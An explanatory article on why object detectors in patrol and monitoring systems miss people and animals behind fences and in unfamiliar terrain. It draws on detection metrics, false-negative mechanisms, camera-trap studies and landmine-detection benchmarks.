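# Why vision-based patrol systems miss objects behind fences and in unfamiliar terrain

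## What does a vision-based patrol system do, and what counts as a miss?

A vision-based patrol system watches a place through cameras and alerts somebody when a person, a vehicle or an animal appears. The cameras may be mounted on security robots in car parks and offices, on masts along forested borders, on drones that search hillsides for lost walkers, or on trees, where biologists use them to count wildlife. They produce more pictures than anyone can look at, so software sorts the pictures first and people look mostly at the ones it flags. The software is an object *detector*, a model that takes an image and returns a box for each object it finds, with a class label ("person", "car") and a confidence score. A *miss*, or false negative, is an object that is present but that the detector does not report.

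In commercial systems, a person usually reviews what the detector flags. *Robots are your new office security guard* (Kingson, 2023) describes robots that roam office hallways looking for unusual motion or propped-open doors and report to a staffed call center. Knightscope, a Silicon Valley maker of security robots, describes a similar process in which a human supervisor assesses the risk and decides whether to escalate, and a licensed guard responds on site. Human reviewers can dismiss a false alarm, but they can do little about something the detector misses unless someone happens to be watching the live video.

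### From frame to alarm

The detector receives each camera frame as numbers. Birchfield (2026) explains in *Introduction to Computer Vision* that a color image is a grid of pixels, each with three values, for red, green and blue, that normally range from 0 to 255. A high-definition frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels holds about 6.2 million of these numbers. A neural network, which here is a long chain of filters set by training, condenses them into *features*, a coarser grid in which each cell holds a list of numbers summarizing the edges, textures and shapes in its patch of the image. The later steps work from these features, so they cannot recover any detail lost at this stage.

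Then come candidate boxes. The textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, walks through a well-known design called Faster R-CNN. At every cell of the feature grid the network lays down a set of reference boxes, or anchors, commonly nine of them (three sizes in three proportions). A grid of 60 by 34 cells gets 18,360 anchors. For each one the network computes an "objectness" score, which rates whether the box holds any object at all or just background, and four corrections that shift and stretch the box. For an anchor with center $x_a$ and width $w_a$, the corrected values are

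$$x = x_a + \Delta x \cdot w_a, \qquad w = w_a \cdot e^{\Delta w},$$

and the vertical position and height follow the same pattern. An anchor 128 pixels wide with $\Delta x = 0.1$ and $\Delta w = -0.5$ moves 13 pixels to the right and narrows to 78 pixels, which is nearer to the outline of somebody standing up.

Most of these boxes cover the same few objects. The detector ranks them by score and deletes any box that overlaps too much with a higher-scoring one. This step, called non-maximum suppression, cuts thousands of candidates to hundreds. A second stage uses the features inside each remaining box to score every class and adjust the box again, normally followed by another round of suppression. When two people walk shoulder to shoulder, their boxes can overlap so much that suppression deletes one person's box.

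Other detectors produce the same kind of output in fewer steps. YOLO ("You Only Look Once") has no separate proposal stage. It divides the image into a grid, originally 7 by 7, and each cell predicts boxes and classes for objects whose centers fall inside it. This takes only one pass through the network, which suits drones and robots that need detections many times a second. The survey *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) also describes query-based detectors, which turn a set of learned queries directly into boxes and labels. A detector's design affects both its speed and the stage at which it can miss an object.

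Whatever the route, Gammelli and colleagues define the result as a set

$$\mathcal{D} = \{(b_i, c_i, s_i)\}_{i=1}^{N},$$

where $b_i$ is a box, $c_i$ is a class from a list that the designers fixed beforehand, and $s_i$ is a confidence score between 0 and 1. Note that $N$ can be zero. An empty set is the correct output for an empty field, and it is also the output for a field with an undetected person in it. The format has no entry for "something may be here that I cannot make out".

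Finally, the system discards every box whose score falls below a *confidence threshold* and applies an alarm rule to the rest. The rule might, for example, raise an alarm if a "person" box is inside the marked zone for several frames in a row.

### Recall, precision and the threshold

Testers score a detector on pictures in which people have drawn a true box around every object. They match the detector's boxes to the true ones by *intersection over union* (IoU), the area where two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. If the true box around a person is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and a predicted box of the same size sits 10 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 3,000 square pixels, the total area is 5,000, and the IoU is 0.6. With the common cut-off of 0.5, that counts as a detection. If the predicted box is 20 pixels too far to the right, the IoU drops to 0.33 and the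 tester records both a false alarm and a miss, although a guard who looked at the alarm would spot the person at once. A lenient cut-off is therefore probably better for patrol work, and readers need to know which cut-off was used to interpret a published miss rate.

The matches determine two ratios. *Recall* is the share of objects present that the detector reports, and *precision* is the share of reported boxes that are correct.

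Suppose ten people appear in a set of test frames and the detector returns twelve "person" boxes. Eight of the boxes each match a different person, with scores of 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.86, 0.71, 0.64, 0.45 and 0.33. The other four are on a signpost (0.78), two bushes (0.52 and 0.38) and a shadow (0.21). Two of the ten people get no box at any score.

| Threshold | People reported | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall |
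|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.8 removes all three false alarms but makes the system miss four more people. Lowering it can recover people whose boxes scored too low, but not the two people who never had a box. These two kinds of miss need different fixes, but recall counts them together.

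Research papers usually report a single number that covers all thresholds at once. To get the *average precision* for a class, go down the list of boxes from the highest score, note the precision each time a correct box turns up, add these values and divide by the number of objects present. In the example that gives

$$\tfrac{1}{10}\left(1+1+1+1+\tfrac{5}{6}+\tfrac{6}{7}+\tfrac{7}{9}+\tfrac{8}{11}\right) \approx 0.72.$$

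*Mean average precision* (mAP) is the mean of average precision over all classes, and in some benchmarks over several IoU cut-offs as well. It is a reasonable way to compare detectors, but a poor guide to what a patrol will miss, because a deployed system runs at one threshold and mAP averages over all of them. It also doesn't show where the misses occur. Suppose the two people without a box stood behind a fence and the other eight stood in the open. At a threshold of 0.3, recall is then 100% in the open and zero behind the fence. A *blind spot* is a set of conditions that one can describe and in which recall is far below the system's average. The rarer fences are in the test pictures, the less a blind spot behind them lowers mAP.

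Benchmarks count objects per frame, but a guard cares whether the system detects an intrusion at all. At 30 frames a second, someone who crosses the view in ten seconds appears in 300 frames, and one good run of detections is enough to catch them. Misses in successive frames are not independent, however, because the fence or unfamiliar hillside that contributes to a miss in one frame is still there in the next. If they were independent, a recall of 0.6 per frame would leave about one chance in ten thousand of missing a person in all of ten frames, but that calculation does not hold for people behind fences or in unfamiliar terrain.

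### Why nobody notices a miss

When a bush sets off an alarm, an operator looks at the image, sees a bush and closes the alarm. The supplier can then add the image to the training set or adjust the threshold. When the detector misses a person, it raises no alarm, so the log looks the same as if nobody had been there. Anyone with the alarm log can calculate precision, the share of alarms that were correct. Recall, the share of people present who were detected, also requires knowing how many people were there. In the field, nobody knows that number unless someone staged the intrusion or another source, such as a second sensor or footprints, revealed it.

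This lopsided feedback pushes the threshold up. Gammelli and colleagues give about 30 frames a second as a typical rate for a drone's detector, or 864,000 frames in an eight-hour shift. If one frame in ten thousand sets off a false alarm, the guards get about 86 false alarms per shift. They will complain, with good reason, and the easy remedy is to raise the threshold. This reduces the false alarms but causes more misses, which go unrecorded.

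An uneventful patrol log doesn't show that a robot missed nothing. In Dublin, Ohio, a Knightscope police robot that the city named DubBot patrolled a parking garage from July 2025 until the city ended the pilot in May 2026. *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year* (Vugrincic, 2026) reports that the robot identified no criminal incidents and helped with no arrests, at a final cost of $67,548. The Fox News columnist Knutsson adds that the city collected no other performance metrics. The published record doesn't show whether the garage had no incidents or the robot missed them.

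### How security robots have fared

Dublin is one of many places that have given up on such machines. People were still hopeful about them in 2023, when Kingson cited an estimate by the research firm Forrester that replacing a human guard with a robot could save a company $79,000 a year. She also listed mishaps, including a robot that drove into a fountain and others that failed to respond to people in distress. By 2026, the nonprofit outlet Proof News had reviewed news articles and contacted contract holders. Its investigation, published by 404 Media as *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, found at least 21 deployments in the United States since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended.

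The recorded reasons for ending these pilots have little to do with detection. New York let its pilot in the Times Square subway station expire in 2024; officers had to chaperone the robot, according to the San Antonio Report. San Antonio's airport planned to use a robot to answer alarms at improperly opened doors, but dropped it after a one-month test. An airport spokesperson told Proof News that it struggled with badge scanning, communication and navigation, and Knutsson mentions trouble with camera focus and the live video feed. Salem, Oregon, ended a three-month pilot in a parking garage for lack of funding.

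The figure of 13 out of 21 counts ended contracts and can't be read as a failure rate for machine vision, because the investigation gives no figures for recall, misses or false alarms. The industry is still operating. Knightscope (2026) reported a record second quarter and planned to start deploying its next robot, the K7, before the end of the year. It has also bought a human guard firm, and *Knightscope Details K7 Rollout Plans, Security Integration Challenges* (Bosch, 2026) describes a strategy of combining the robots with traditional guarding.

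Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told Proof News that AI decision systems do well in narrow circumstances but can perform "miserably" outside their training data. Her remark applies to detection only in general terms.

### Outside the training data

A detector's *training distribution* is the range and frequency of scenes, objects and conditions from which its training pictures came. Frequency matters as much as range, since a dozen snow scenes among a hundred thousand pictures barely cover snow. A picture is *out-of-distribution* for a detector if it comes from scenes or conditions that are absent or rare in that detector's training distribution. For example, a pine forest at dusk is ordinary for a wildlife camera but may be out-of-distribution for a robot whose training pictures came from car parks. The boundary is not sharp, and a picture can be familiar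 in one respect and unfamiliar in another.

People often use "out-of-distribution" for any surprising failure, which runs together three situations that are worth keeping apart.

An *unfamiliar background* can cause a miss even when the object is in full view and belongs to a class on the detector's list. For example, the detector may miss a person standing on bare scree if every person in its training pictures stood on tarmac or grass. It would probably find the same person if they were pasted into a picture of a familiar street.

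A *hidden object* is partly covered by an *occluder*, something between it and the camera. This can happen even in familiar terrain, and pasting the visible part of the object into another scene does not restore the missing pixels. A mesh fence or foliage leaves only many small, separate pieces of the object in view. This *fragmented occlusion* makes detection harder than a wall that hides a person's legs but leaves the torso whole.

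A detector can miss an *object of a kind never seen* even in plain view in a familiar place, because the object's class is not on the detector's list. A detector trained on people and cars has no correct label for a paraglider, so it may return a box with the wrong label, or nothing. Testers usually score only the classes on the list, so they don't count the omission as an error, though the operator of a border camera surely would. The boundary of this category is unclear, because someone crawling under a blanket belongs to the class "person" but may not look like any person in the training pictures.

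The situations can also occur together. If a detector misses a person behind a mesh fence in scrubland, and the only result is a low recall figure for that site, an engineer cannot tell whether to collect more pictures of scrubland or of fences, or to move the camera.

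## At which stage inside the detector does the object disappear?

A low recall figure also doesn't show which part of the detector failed. In every miss, the detector outputs no box that matches the person. It may have had a well-placed box and discarded it, or it may never have had one. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) traces misses to the component that caused them and sorts them into five *false negative mechanisms*. The scheme covers two families of anchor-box detector. Two-stage designs such as Faster R-CNN select a limited number of candidate boxes before classifying them, while one-stage designs such as RetinaNet classify every anchor directly.

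### Five mechanisms and the test for each

Tracing a miss requires the object's true box and class and the detector's intermediate results: the candidate boxes (*proposals*), the same boxes after adjustment, and each box's score for every class. Miller and colleagues count a box as localizing the object if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5, and they require a class score of at least 0.3.

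A miss is a *proposal process* failure if no proposal localizes the object. In Faster R-CNN, this happens when none of the region proposal network's boxes fit the object, or when those that fit have objectness scores too low to be kept. For a 640 by 480 pixel image, Faster R-CNN keeps 1,000 proposals and RetinaNet keeps all 163,206 of its anchors, so this failure should be much rarer in RetinaNet.

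The *regressor* shifts and stretches each proposal, and sometimes this ruins one that already fit the object. A miss counts as a regressor failure if at least one proposal localized the object but no adjusted box does.

In the remaining cases, an adjusted box does localize the object, and Miller and colleagues attribute the miss to the classifier. In *background classification*, no well-placed box scores at least 0.3 for any class on the list. In *interclass classification*, at least one well-placed box scores 0.3 or more for a wrong class, but none does for the correct class, as when a crawling person is labeled "dog".

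*Classifier calibration* covers misses where a well-placed box scored at least 0.3 for the correct class, but non-maximum suppression deleted it. Suppression kept an overlapping box instead, either one that scored higher but fit the object less well or one that belonged to someone standing nearby.

The network that extracts the features has no mechanism of its own in this scheme, because it neither places boxes nor classifies them.

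### Most misses are background classifications

Miller and colleagues ran both detectors on two sets of pictures from the internet, COCO and ExDark, and two from robots, iCubWorldT and SubT. COCO is the standard benchmark, with 80 classes of everyday objects, and ExDark consists of low-light pictures. For iCubWorldT, a person turned objects in front of a humanoid robot; the test used books, bottles and cups. The SubT pictures come from the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, where robots searched an unknown underground environment for survivors, backpacks and other targets.

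| Pictures | Detector | Objects missed | Proposal | Regressor | Background | Interclass | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Faster R-CNN | 28.8% | 20.0% | 2.5% | 58.2% | 12.2% | 7.1% |
| COCO | RetinaNet | 32.7% | 5.9% | 0.1% | 77.9% | 9.5% | 6.6% |
| ExDark | Faster R-CNN | 28.4% | 7.1% | 2.3% | 54.0% | 23.0% | 13.6% |
| ExDark | RetinaNet | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.9% | 20.4% | 12.7% |
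| iCubWorldT | Faster R-CNN | 37.5% | – | – | – | about 56% | – |
| iCubWorldT | RetinaNet | 48.5% | – | – | – | about 64% | – |
| SubT | Faster R-CNN | 17.2% | – | – | 82.8% | – | – |
| SubT | RetinaNet | 16.5% | – | – | 94.6% | – | – |

The last five columns are shares of the misses. For the robot pictures, Miller and colleagues give exact numbers only for the largest share, and the iCubWorldT values follow from their reported increases over COCO.

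On COCO, the classifier accounts for 77.5% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 94% of RetinaNet's, and the regressor accounts for almost none. Faster R-CNN filters out background in the proposal network and again in the classifier, and it loses objects at both stages. RetinaNet does so only in the classifier. Using a larger feature extractor hardly changed each component's share of the misses.

TIDE, a widely used tool that compares only the final boxes with the true ones, attributes about 40% of the same misses at least partly to poor localization. In most of those cases, however, the detector had produced a well-fitting box but discarded it because of its score.

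The COCO shares don't carry over to robots. Fixing everything except background classification would remove 41% of Faster R-CNN's misses on COCO but only 17.5% on the SubT pictures. On iCubWorldT, which has odd viewpoints, confusion between classes dominates instead. The SubT results can't be taken as typical of unfamiliar terrain, because for that test Miller and colleagues used detectors trained on about 28,000 pictures that the competing team had collected itself. That probably explains the low miss rate. For the other tests they used detectors trained on COCO. None of their results separate objects in the open from objects behind something, so the shares for people behind fences could be quite different.

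Results from newer detectors mostly agree about the background. In *Are All Marine Species Created Equal?*, Wille, Fischer and Raine (2025) trained the detector YOLO11 to find one seafloor species at a time. With equal numbers of training examples, it missed 76% of scallops, which blend into the seabed, and between 32% and 48% of sea urchins, sea cucumbers and starfish. When it did find an animal, it usually drew the box accurately. Leaving out the training pictures that contained no scallops raised scallop recall from 24% to 74%, but about three quarters of the reported boxes were then wrong. The pictures evidently held enough information to find most of the scallops, but finding them this way produced too many false alarms for a patrol.

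Missed objects also reduce accuracy more than any other type of error on drone images. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) reports that they still lowered an improved detector's mAP on the VisDrone benchmark by 10.2 points, compared with 6.4 points for false alarms on background. The analysis used TIDE, which classifies errors in the detector's final output, so it doesn't show which component failed.

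*PCB-MC* (2026) provides a counter-example from circuit boards, where the detector must find spots with a missing component. In the failures the paper shows, one-stage detectors produced no candidate box over the empty spot. A two-stage detector succeeded when a proposal covered the spot. Cutting the picture into enlarged tiles helped little, which suggests that the detectors had not learned to treat such a spot as an object.

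Error analysis often leaves out missed objects. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) uses the internal data behind each reported box to estimate the chance that the box is wrong. A missed object has no reported box, so the paper excludes misses from this estimate and counts them separately.

### One person behind a mesh

The example below follows the steps of Faster R-CNN with invented numbers. A person whose true bounding box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high stands behind a mesh that leaves only small pieces of them visible.

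The region proposal network scores the anchors around a person behind a wire fence. These anchors contain mostly wire, with scraps of clothing in between, so the network may discard them if a thousand other boxes in the image score higher. In that case no proposal localizes the person, and later stages cannot detect the person.

Suppose one proposal gets through but covers only a 40-by-40-pixel patch where the torso shows. Its IoU with the true box is 1,600/4,000, or 0.4. If no other box in the area fits better, the miss is still a proposal failure. If a proposal enclosed the whole person but the regressor shrank it to the patch, the miss is a regressor failure. The guard still gets an alarm in either case if the classifier labels the patch "person" with a high score.

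In the next case, an adjusted box encloses the whole person, but much of the box is fence. The classifier gives "person" a score of 0.04 and every other class a lower score, which makes this a background classification. If "bicycle" had scored 0.4, it would be an interclass error, and an alarm rule that covers only people would not be triggered by the box.

Duplicate removal can also delete the more accurate box. Suppose the detector draws a box of 40 by 85 pixels around most of the figure, with a "person" score of 0.5, and inside it a box of 40 by 45 pixels around the torso, with a score of 0.7. The larger box has an IoU of 0.85 with the true one, and the smaller has only 0.45. Their IoU with each other is 1,800/3,400, or 0.53, which exceeds the usual limit of 0.5, so duplicate removal deletes the larger box because it has the lower score. The tester records a calibration miss, but here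 too a box labelled "person" remains to raise the alarm.

Finally, the detector may produce the right box but give it a low score, such as 0.25. Miller and colleagues' test groups this box with the box that scored 0.04, since neither reaches 0.3 for any class. A patrol system with a threshold of 0.6 also loses boxes that score between 0.3 and 0.6, which Miller and colleagues count as detections. Anyone who uses their scheme should therefore set its score limit to the patrol system's threshold.

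### Detectors that do not delete duplicates

Many current detectors have no suppression step. They descend from DETR, which *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020) introduced. DETR starts with a fixed number of *queries*, learned vectors that each become either a box with a class or "no object". Training matches each true object to exactly one query and pushes the other queries toward "no object". The queries exchange information in a stack of decoder layers, so the network can suppress duplicates itself. Adding non-maximum suppression after the last layers slightly lowered average precision because it deleted correct boxes.

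Transformer detectors therefore don't delete objects in that way. They have counterparts to the other mechanisms, but Miller and colleagues left these detectors to future work, and no one seems to have published a comparable five-way count for them yet. The available studies each look at one part of the process.

The evidence is mixed on whether detectors lose objects at the proposal stage. *Dense Distinct Query for End to End Object Detection* (2023) reports that DETR's few hundred queries reach lower recall than the dense anchors of older designs. In *Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?* (2026), at most 0.2% of requested objects lacked a fitting box among a detector's 300 candidates. A shortage of candidates is probably a minor cause of misses for objects in plain view, but it may matter more for a person visible only in fragments behind a fence.

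In detection transformers, the "no object" class serves as background, and low scores suppress duplicate boxes. Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024) show in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* that these detectors learn to give one box per object a reliable score and the others scores close to zero, even when those boxes fit well. When the network is uncertain about an object, the main box also gets a low score, so the gap between it and the other boxes narrows. A low-scoring box may therefore be a missed person or a duplicate of someone already reported, and the detector's output doesn't distinguish between them.

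A problem similar to the calibration problem also remains. In *Match One, Learn with Graph*, Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026) identified which query had the best class score, the best overlap, the closest position and the closest size for each object. For small objects, these four results were spread over an average of 2.2 queries on COCO and 2.5 on CrowdHuman, a dataset of crowd images. The query with the best box is therefore often not the one with the best score. The researchers did not count how many misses this causes.

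Transformer detectors can also lose an object between decoder layers. *High-Frequency Semantics and Geometric Priors for End-to-End Detection Transformers* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) follows a truck in a drone picture through the three decoder stages of RT-DETR, a fast detector based on DETR. The truck's score fell from 0.62 after the first stage to 0.06 after the second, and the last stage did not restore it. The paper also reports a "fading rate" of 34%. This measure, introduced in *Enhanced Training of Query-Based Object Detection via Selective Query Recollection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), counts correct final detections for which an earlier stage had a better box and a higher score, so it covers objects the detector found, not objects it missed.

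The loss may start earlier, in the part that Miller and colleagues' scheme leaves out. Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, trained networks to rebuild the picture from DETR's internal data at successive stages. Missed objects typically began to fade in the pictures rebuilt from the feature extractor and the encoder, and were gone after the decoder. Judging by eye, the researchers saw this fading in 92 of 100 randomly chosen misses. They looked only at misses, so the result doesn't show how much detected objects fade. Early loss is still plausible because the feature grid is coarse. For a 640 by 480 picture it has 20 by 15 cells, and the person behind the mesh would be little more than one cell wide.

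Detectors that don't suppress duplicates still miss objects. *Bridging Object Detection and Segmentation with Polygon Detection Transformers* (2026) compares two transformer models with one that deletes duplicates. The better transformer, Poly-DETR, detected some difficult objects that the older design missed, but misses still lowered its score by 4.2 points in a TIDE analysis.

### What a lower threshold can recover

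Lowering the confidence threshold is the easiest remedy for an operator to try, but whether it works depends on the stage at which the object was lost. It can recover an object classified as background if the object's score was not too far below the threshold. It may also recover an interclass error, because the detector can output the same box again with the correct label, though an alarm rule that accepts any class would already have caught the object.

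Lowering the score threshold does not fix a calibration miss. The box that suppressed the better-fitting one has a higher score, so it remains at any threshold low enough to admit the other. Raising the overlap limit can keep both boxes. This also produces more duplicates, but they matter less to a guard than in a benchmark score. Neither change fixes a regressor or proposal failure, because there is no well-fitting box to recover. Keeping more than 1,000 proposals might help with a proposal failure if a fitting box was ranked too low.

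On COCO, these three mechanisms account for 29.6% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 12.6% of RetinaNet's. Lowering the threshold below 0.3 could recover at most the other 70% and 87%. The true figures are lower, perhaps much lower, because many of those boxes may have scored close to zero, and a threshold that low would also let through boxes around bushes and fence posts. Miller and colleagues don't report the score distribution, so an operator would have to log the scores in a test with people standing behind the actual fence.

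## Why does a detector lose objects when the terrain is new?

A detector drops more people on an unfamiliar hillside than on a familiar street, even when they stand in the open. Knowing the stage at which it drops them does not explain this difference. There are three plausible explanations.

The detector may use the surroundings as a cue. Each cell of the feature grid draws on a wide patch of the image, so the numbers that describe a person also describe the ground around them. Training strengthens whatever predicts the right answer on the training images, so if nearly everyone in those images stands on tarmac, tarmac raises the score for "person".

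The detector may also have learned to recognize only some surroundings as background. During training, every part of a picture outside the labeled boxes is an example of background. New terrain has textures missing from those examples, so the detector might mistake a boulder for a person, or treat a person among boulders as background.

The person may also look different. Low sun, infrared light, leaf shade or a steeper camera angle changes the pixels on the person, and therefore the features the detector computes from them, whatever the background.

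A toy formula shows how each of these produces a miss. Let $o$ be the evidence from the person's own pixels, $c$ the evidence from the surroundings, and the score

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(o+c)}}.$$

Suppose that on tarmac $o = 0.3$ and $c = 1.7$, which gives a score of 0.88. On terrain that training never linked to people, $c$ is 0 and the score drops to 0.57. On terrain that resembles what the detector learned as empty background, $c$ might be −1, which gives a score of 0.33. If the ground is familiar but harsh light lowers $o$ to −1.5, the score is 0.55. At a threshold of 0.6, the last three cases are all misses, and the detector's output does not show which cause was responsible. Real networks do not compute $o$ and $c$ separately, so distinguishing their effects takes experiments.

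If a detector misses an object because of its surroundings, it should miss the same object when it is moved to another background and find it again when the background is cropped away. If the object's own appearance has changed, cropping should help much less. A detector with gaps in what it learned as background should also raise false alarms on new rocks and bushes.

### Twenty cameras in the American Southwest

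The founding experiment comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which used pictures from camera traps. Biologists fix a camera trap in one spot, and it takes a picture when something warm or moving passes. All the pictures from one camera therefore share a background, and no photographer chooses the moment or the framing.

The researchers used 57,868 pictures from 20 camera locations. They picked nine locations at random as unfamiliar test places and one for tuning. The other ten supplied the training pictures, taken on even days of the month, and the familiar test pictures, taken on odd days. Alternating days kept the seasons the same in these two sets. This left 13,553 training pictures, 15,827 test pictures from familiar places and 23,275 from unfamiliar ones. All the cameras stood in the same region and photographed much the same animals, so the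 change of terrain was mild.

| Measure | Familiar places | Unfamiliar places |
|---|---|---|
| Classification error, whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Classification error, cropped animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Detection mAP, single frames | 77.10 | 70.17 |
| Detection mAP, most confident frame of a sequence | 84.78 | 84.09 |
| Detection mAP, any frame of a sequence | 94.95 | 92.13 |

The detection rows are for Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-101 feature extractor; a second extractor gave similar results. Beery and colleagues summarize the single-frame result as about 30% more error. They treat the distance from a perfect mAP of 100 as the error, so

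$$\frac{(100-70.17)-(100-77.10)}{100-77.10} = \frac{29.83-22.90}{22.90} \approx 0.30.$$

mAP reflects both misses and false alarms, so the 30% figure does not mean that the detector missed 30% more animals. Relative figures also depend heavily on the starting point. In the last row of the table, a loss of less than three points counts as 56% more error because the initial error was so small.

The gap between familiar and unfamiliar places nearly closes when each sequence of pictures is judged by its best frame. A camera trap takes up to five pictures per trigger, about a second apart. Under the "most confident" rule, a sequence is correct if the highest-scoring box in any frame matches the animal. At unfamiliar places, the detector mainly missed animals in difficult frames, where they were dark, blurred, distant or partly hidden, and most sequences also included an easier frame. This suggests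 that a patrol camera can still detect somebody who walks across open ground, but it helps little with somebody who stays in the bushes, where every frame is difficult. The detectors also drew 99 false boxes for each correct one, a precision of 1%, at a recall of 95%.

### What cropping the animal shows

Cropping removes most of the background, and it cut the gap in classification error between familiar and unfamiliar places from 22 percentage points to 11. The scenery therefore probably accounts for a good part of the loss, although cropping also enlarges the animal, which helps by itself. In relative terms, however, error rose more in unfamiliar places on crops (140%) than on whole pictures (115%). Something other than the wider scenery must also contribute, such as lighting, the type of camera, or the strip of background that remains inside the box.

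Results from later studies are mixed. *SatoyamaCT* (Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues, 2026) classified cropped images of animals from night cameras in three Japanese regions. Accuracy in one region was 16 to 27 percentage points lower with all four feature extractors, and training methods designed to close such gaps did not eliminate the difference. Some regions had photographs and others had video, so the equipment may be part of the cause.

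*Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* (Alsini, 2026), a review of 201 studies of AI for camera traps, identifies a main cause of such losses as detectors learning the scenery in their training images. In one of the reviewed studies, an identification system's accuracy rose from 57% to 95% once the researchers separated the animal from the background. Detectors learn scenery especially easily from a fixed camera, because thousands of its pictures show the same trees. A camera on a mast has the same problem, while a robot that drives around records more varied scenery.

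### More pictures of the same places barely help

Beery and colleagues also trained on a quarter, half and all of the pictures from each training location. Accuracy on cropped animals at unfamiliar places was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4% respectively, so using all the pictures instead of half added only 0.4 percentage points. Going from two training locations to ten also made little difference, though they expected that using many more than ten would narrow the gap.

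They estimated that a class needs 500 training examples to reach a given error rate at familiar places and 10,000, or 20 times as many, to reach it at unfamiliar ones. This estimate is rough because it comes from straight lines fitted to scattered results. The average $r^2$ was 0.26, so the number of examples explained only about a quarter of the variation between classes. With 13,553 training pictures for 15 classes, few classes can have had close to 10,000 examples.

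The experiment changed how researchers build tests. A *held-out location test* uses only places that supplied no training pictures. The yearly iWildCam competitions have split their data this way since 2018. *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (Beery, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) describes a training set of 203,314 pictures from 323 locations and a test set of 60,214 pictures from 91 others, across 12 countries. Beery and colleagues explain that a model that will run at new locations without further training needs a test where familiar backgrounds can't help it.

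Alsini found that only 62% of the 201 studies tested a system beyond its training data in any way, a share that has not risen since 2020. In those that did, scores fell by about 6 to nearly 70 points, though the measures differed between studies. One detector scored 96% in its original test, because related pictures were in both the training and test sets, but only 26% in the field.

### The same object on another background

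Camera-trap tests change the scenery, the light and the animals' distance at once. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) changed only the background. It took COCO photographs that contained a single object, cut the object out and blended it into photographs of other scenes. It then tested five detectors on the resulting images: Faster R-CNN, a YOLO model and three transformer detectors.

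Misses per picture rose by between 90% and 227%, depending on the detector, and the total number of boxes fell by 31% to 44%. The object's own appearance had not changed, so the increase must come from the surroundings, or from traces of the editing. The researchers tried several ways of blending and got the same pattern. (The percentages look dramatic partly because a single object in a COCO photograph is usually easy to find, and a few extra misses then make a large relative increase.)

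To see whether it matters which background replaces the original, they scored each pair of object $o$ and scene type $p$ by how often the two occur together:

$$\text{NPMI}(o,p) = \frac{\log_2 \dfrac{P(o,p)}{P(o)\,P(p)}}{-\log_2 P(o,p)}.$$

Here $P(o)$ is the share of pictures that contain the object, $P(p)$ the share that show the scene, and $P(o,p)$ the share with both. If 10% of pictures contain a car, 1% show a car park and 0.5% show a car in a car park, the pair occurs five times as often as it would by chance, and its score is 2.32/7.64, or 0.30. A score of 0 means the object and scene are unrelated, and a negative score means they appear together less often than they would by chance.

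In the fifth of cases with the least compatible backgrounds, the share of objects with a well-placed box at any confidence fell by 22.5%. Where a box survived, its score fell by only 3.3% on average. Most objects therefore kept a normal score while some lost their box altogether, whereas the toy formula would suggest a gradual decline in scores. Lowering the threshold recovered only part of the lost recall, so an operator should expect it to help less in unfamiliar terrain. This result is slightly at odds with the finding by Miller and colleagues that detectors usually have a well-placed box but classify it as background. However, their count comes from unaltered COCO pictures, and the background-swapping experiment does not identify the stage at which the box was lost.

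The pattern also appears in ordinary photographs. Zlotnikov and colleagues ranked 36,335 objects in unedited COCO pictures by how well they suited their scene. Detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least compatible fifth than in the middle fifth. They also missed 8% to 23% more in the most compatible fifth, where they should have missed fewer if the background were simply a helpful cue. The researchers suggest that detectors learn narrow patterns for typical scenes, including the light and the object's size and position, and do worse when a picture only partly matches them. Typical scenes may also be more crowded, and researchers can't rule out that explanation using unedited photographs.

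The same study supports the explanation that detectors lose objects in new terrain because the objects themselves look different. Rotating an object within its original scene raised misses by 94% on average, and shrinking it raised them by 106%. A person's image changes in similar ways when a drone climbs or a camera is mounted at a new angle.

False alarms fell by 33% to 61% on the new backgrounds. However, the researchers had deliberately picked backgrounds in which another detector found nothing, so the drop is only weak evidence that detectors don't mistake unfamiliar scenery for objects.

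### Landmines in Italy and the United States

*SULAND_v2* by Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) is the most detailed current comparison of how detectors perform on new terrain. It covers detecting landmines on the surface, a task for low-flying drones and ground robots. The images come from a ground robot's videos and show harmless stand-ins for two small mines, the PFM-1 and the PMA-2.

The researchers trained 35 detectors from nine families on 22,756 pictures from Italy, which show grass and gravel in sun, cloud and shadow. The familiar test used 3,743 pictures from other Italian video sequences. The unfamiliar test used 4,436 pictures from the United States, with different vegetation, slopes, camera angles and distances, more hidden mines, and mines of other sizes and colors. All 35 detectors did worse on the pictures from the United States.

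| Detector family | Models | mAP, Italy | mAP, US | Recall, Italy | Recall, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF-DETR | 2 | 85–88 | 60–80 | 79–81% | 47–68% |
| Faster R-CNN | 2 | 85–87 | 72–75 | 75–79% | 58–60% |
| D-FINE | 5 | 76–79 | 30–57 | 73–76% | 27–54% |
| YOLO11 | 5 | 86–91 | 39–53 | 81–84% | 28–43% |
| YOLOv12 | 5 | 88–91 | 39–52 | 83–85% | 31–40% |
| YOLO-Worldv2 | 4 | 88–90 | 42–51 | 79–84% | 27–39% |
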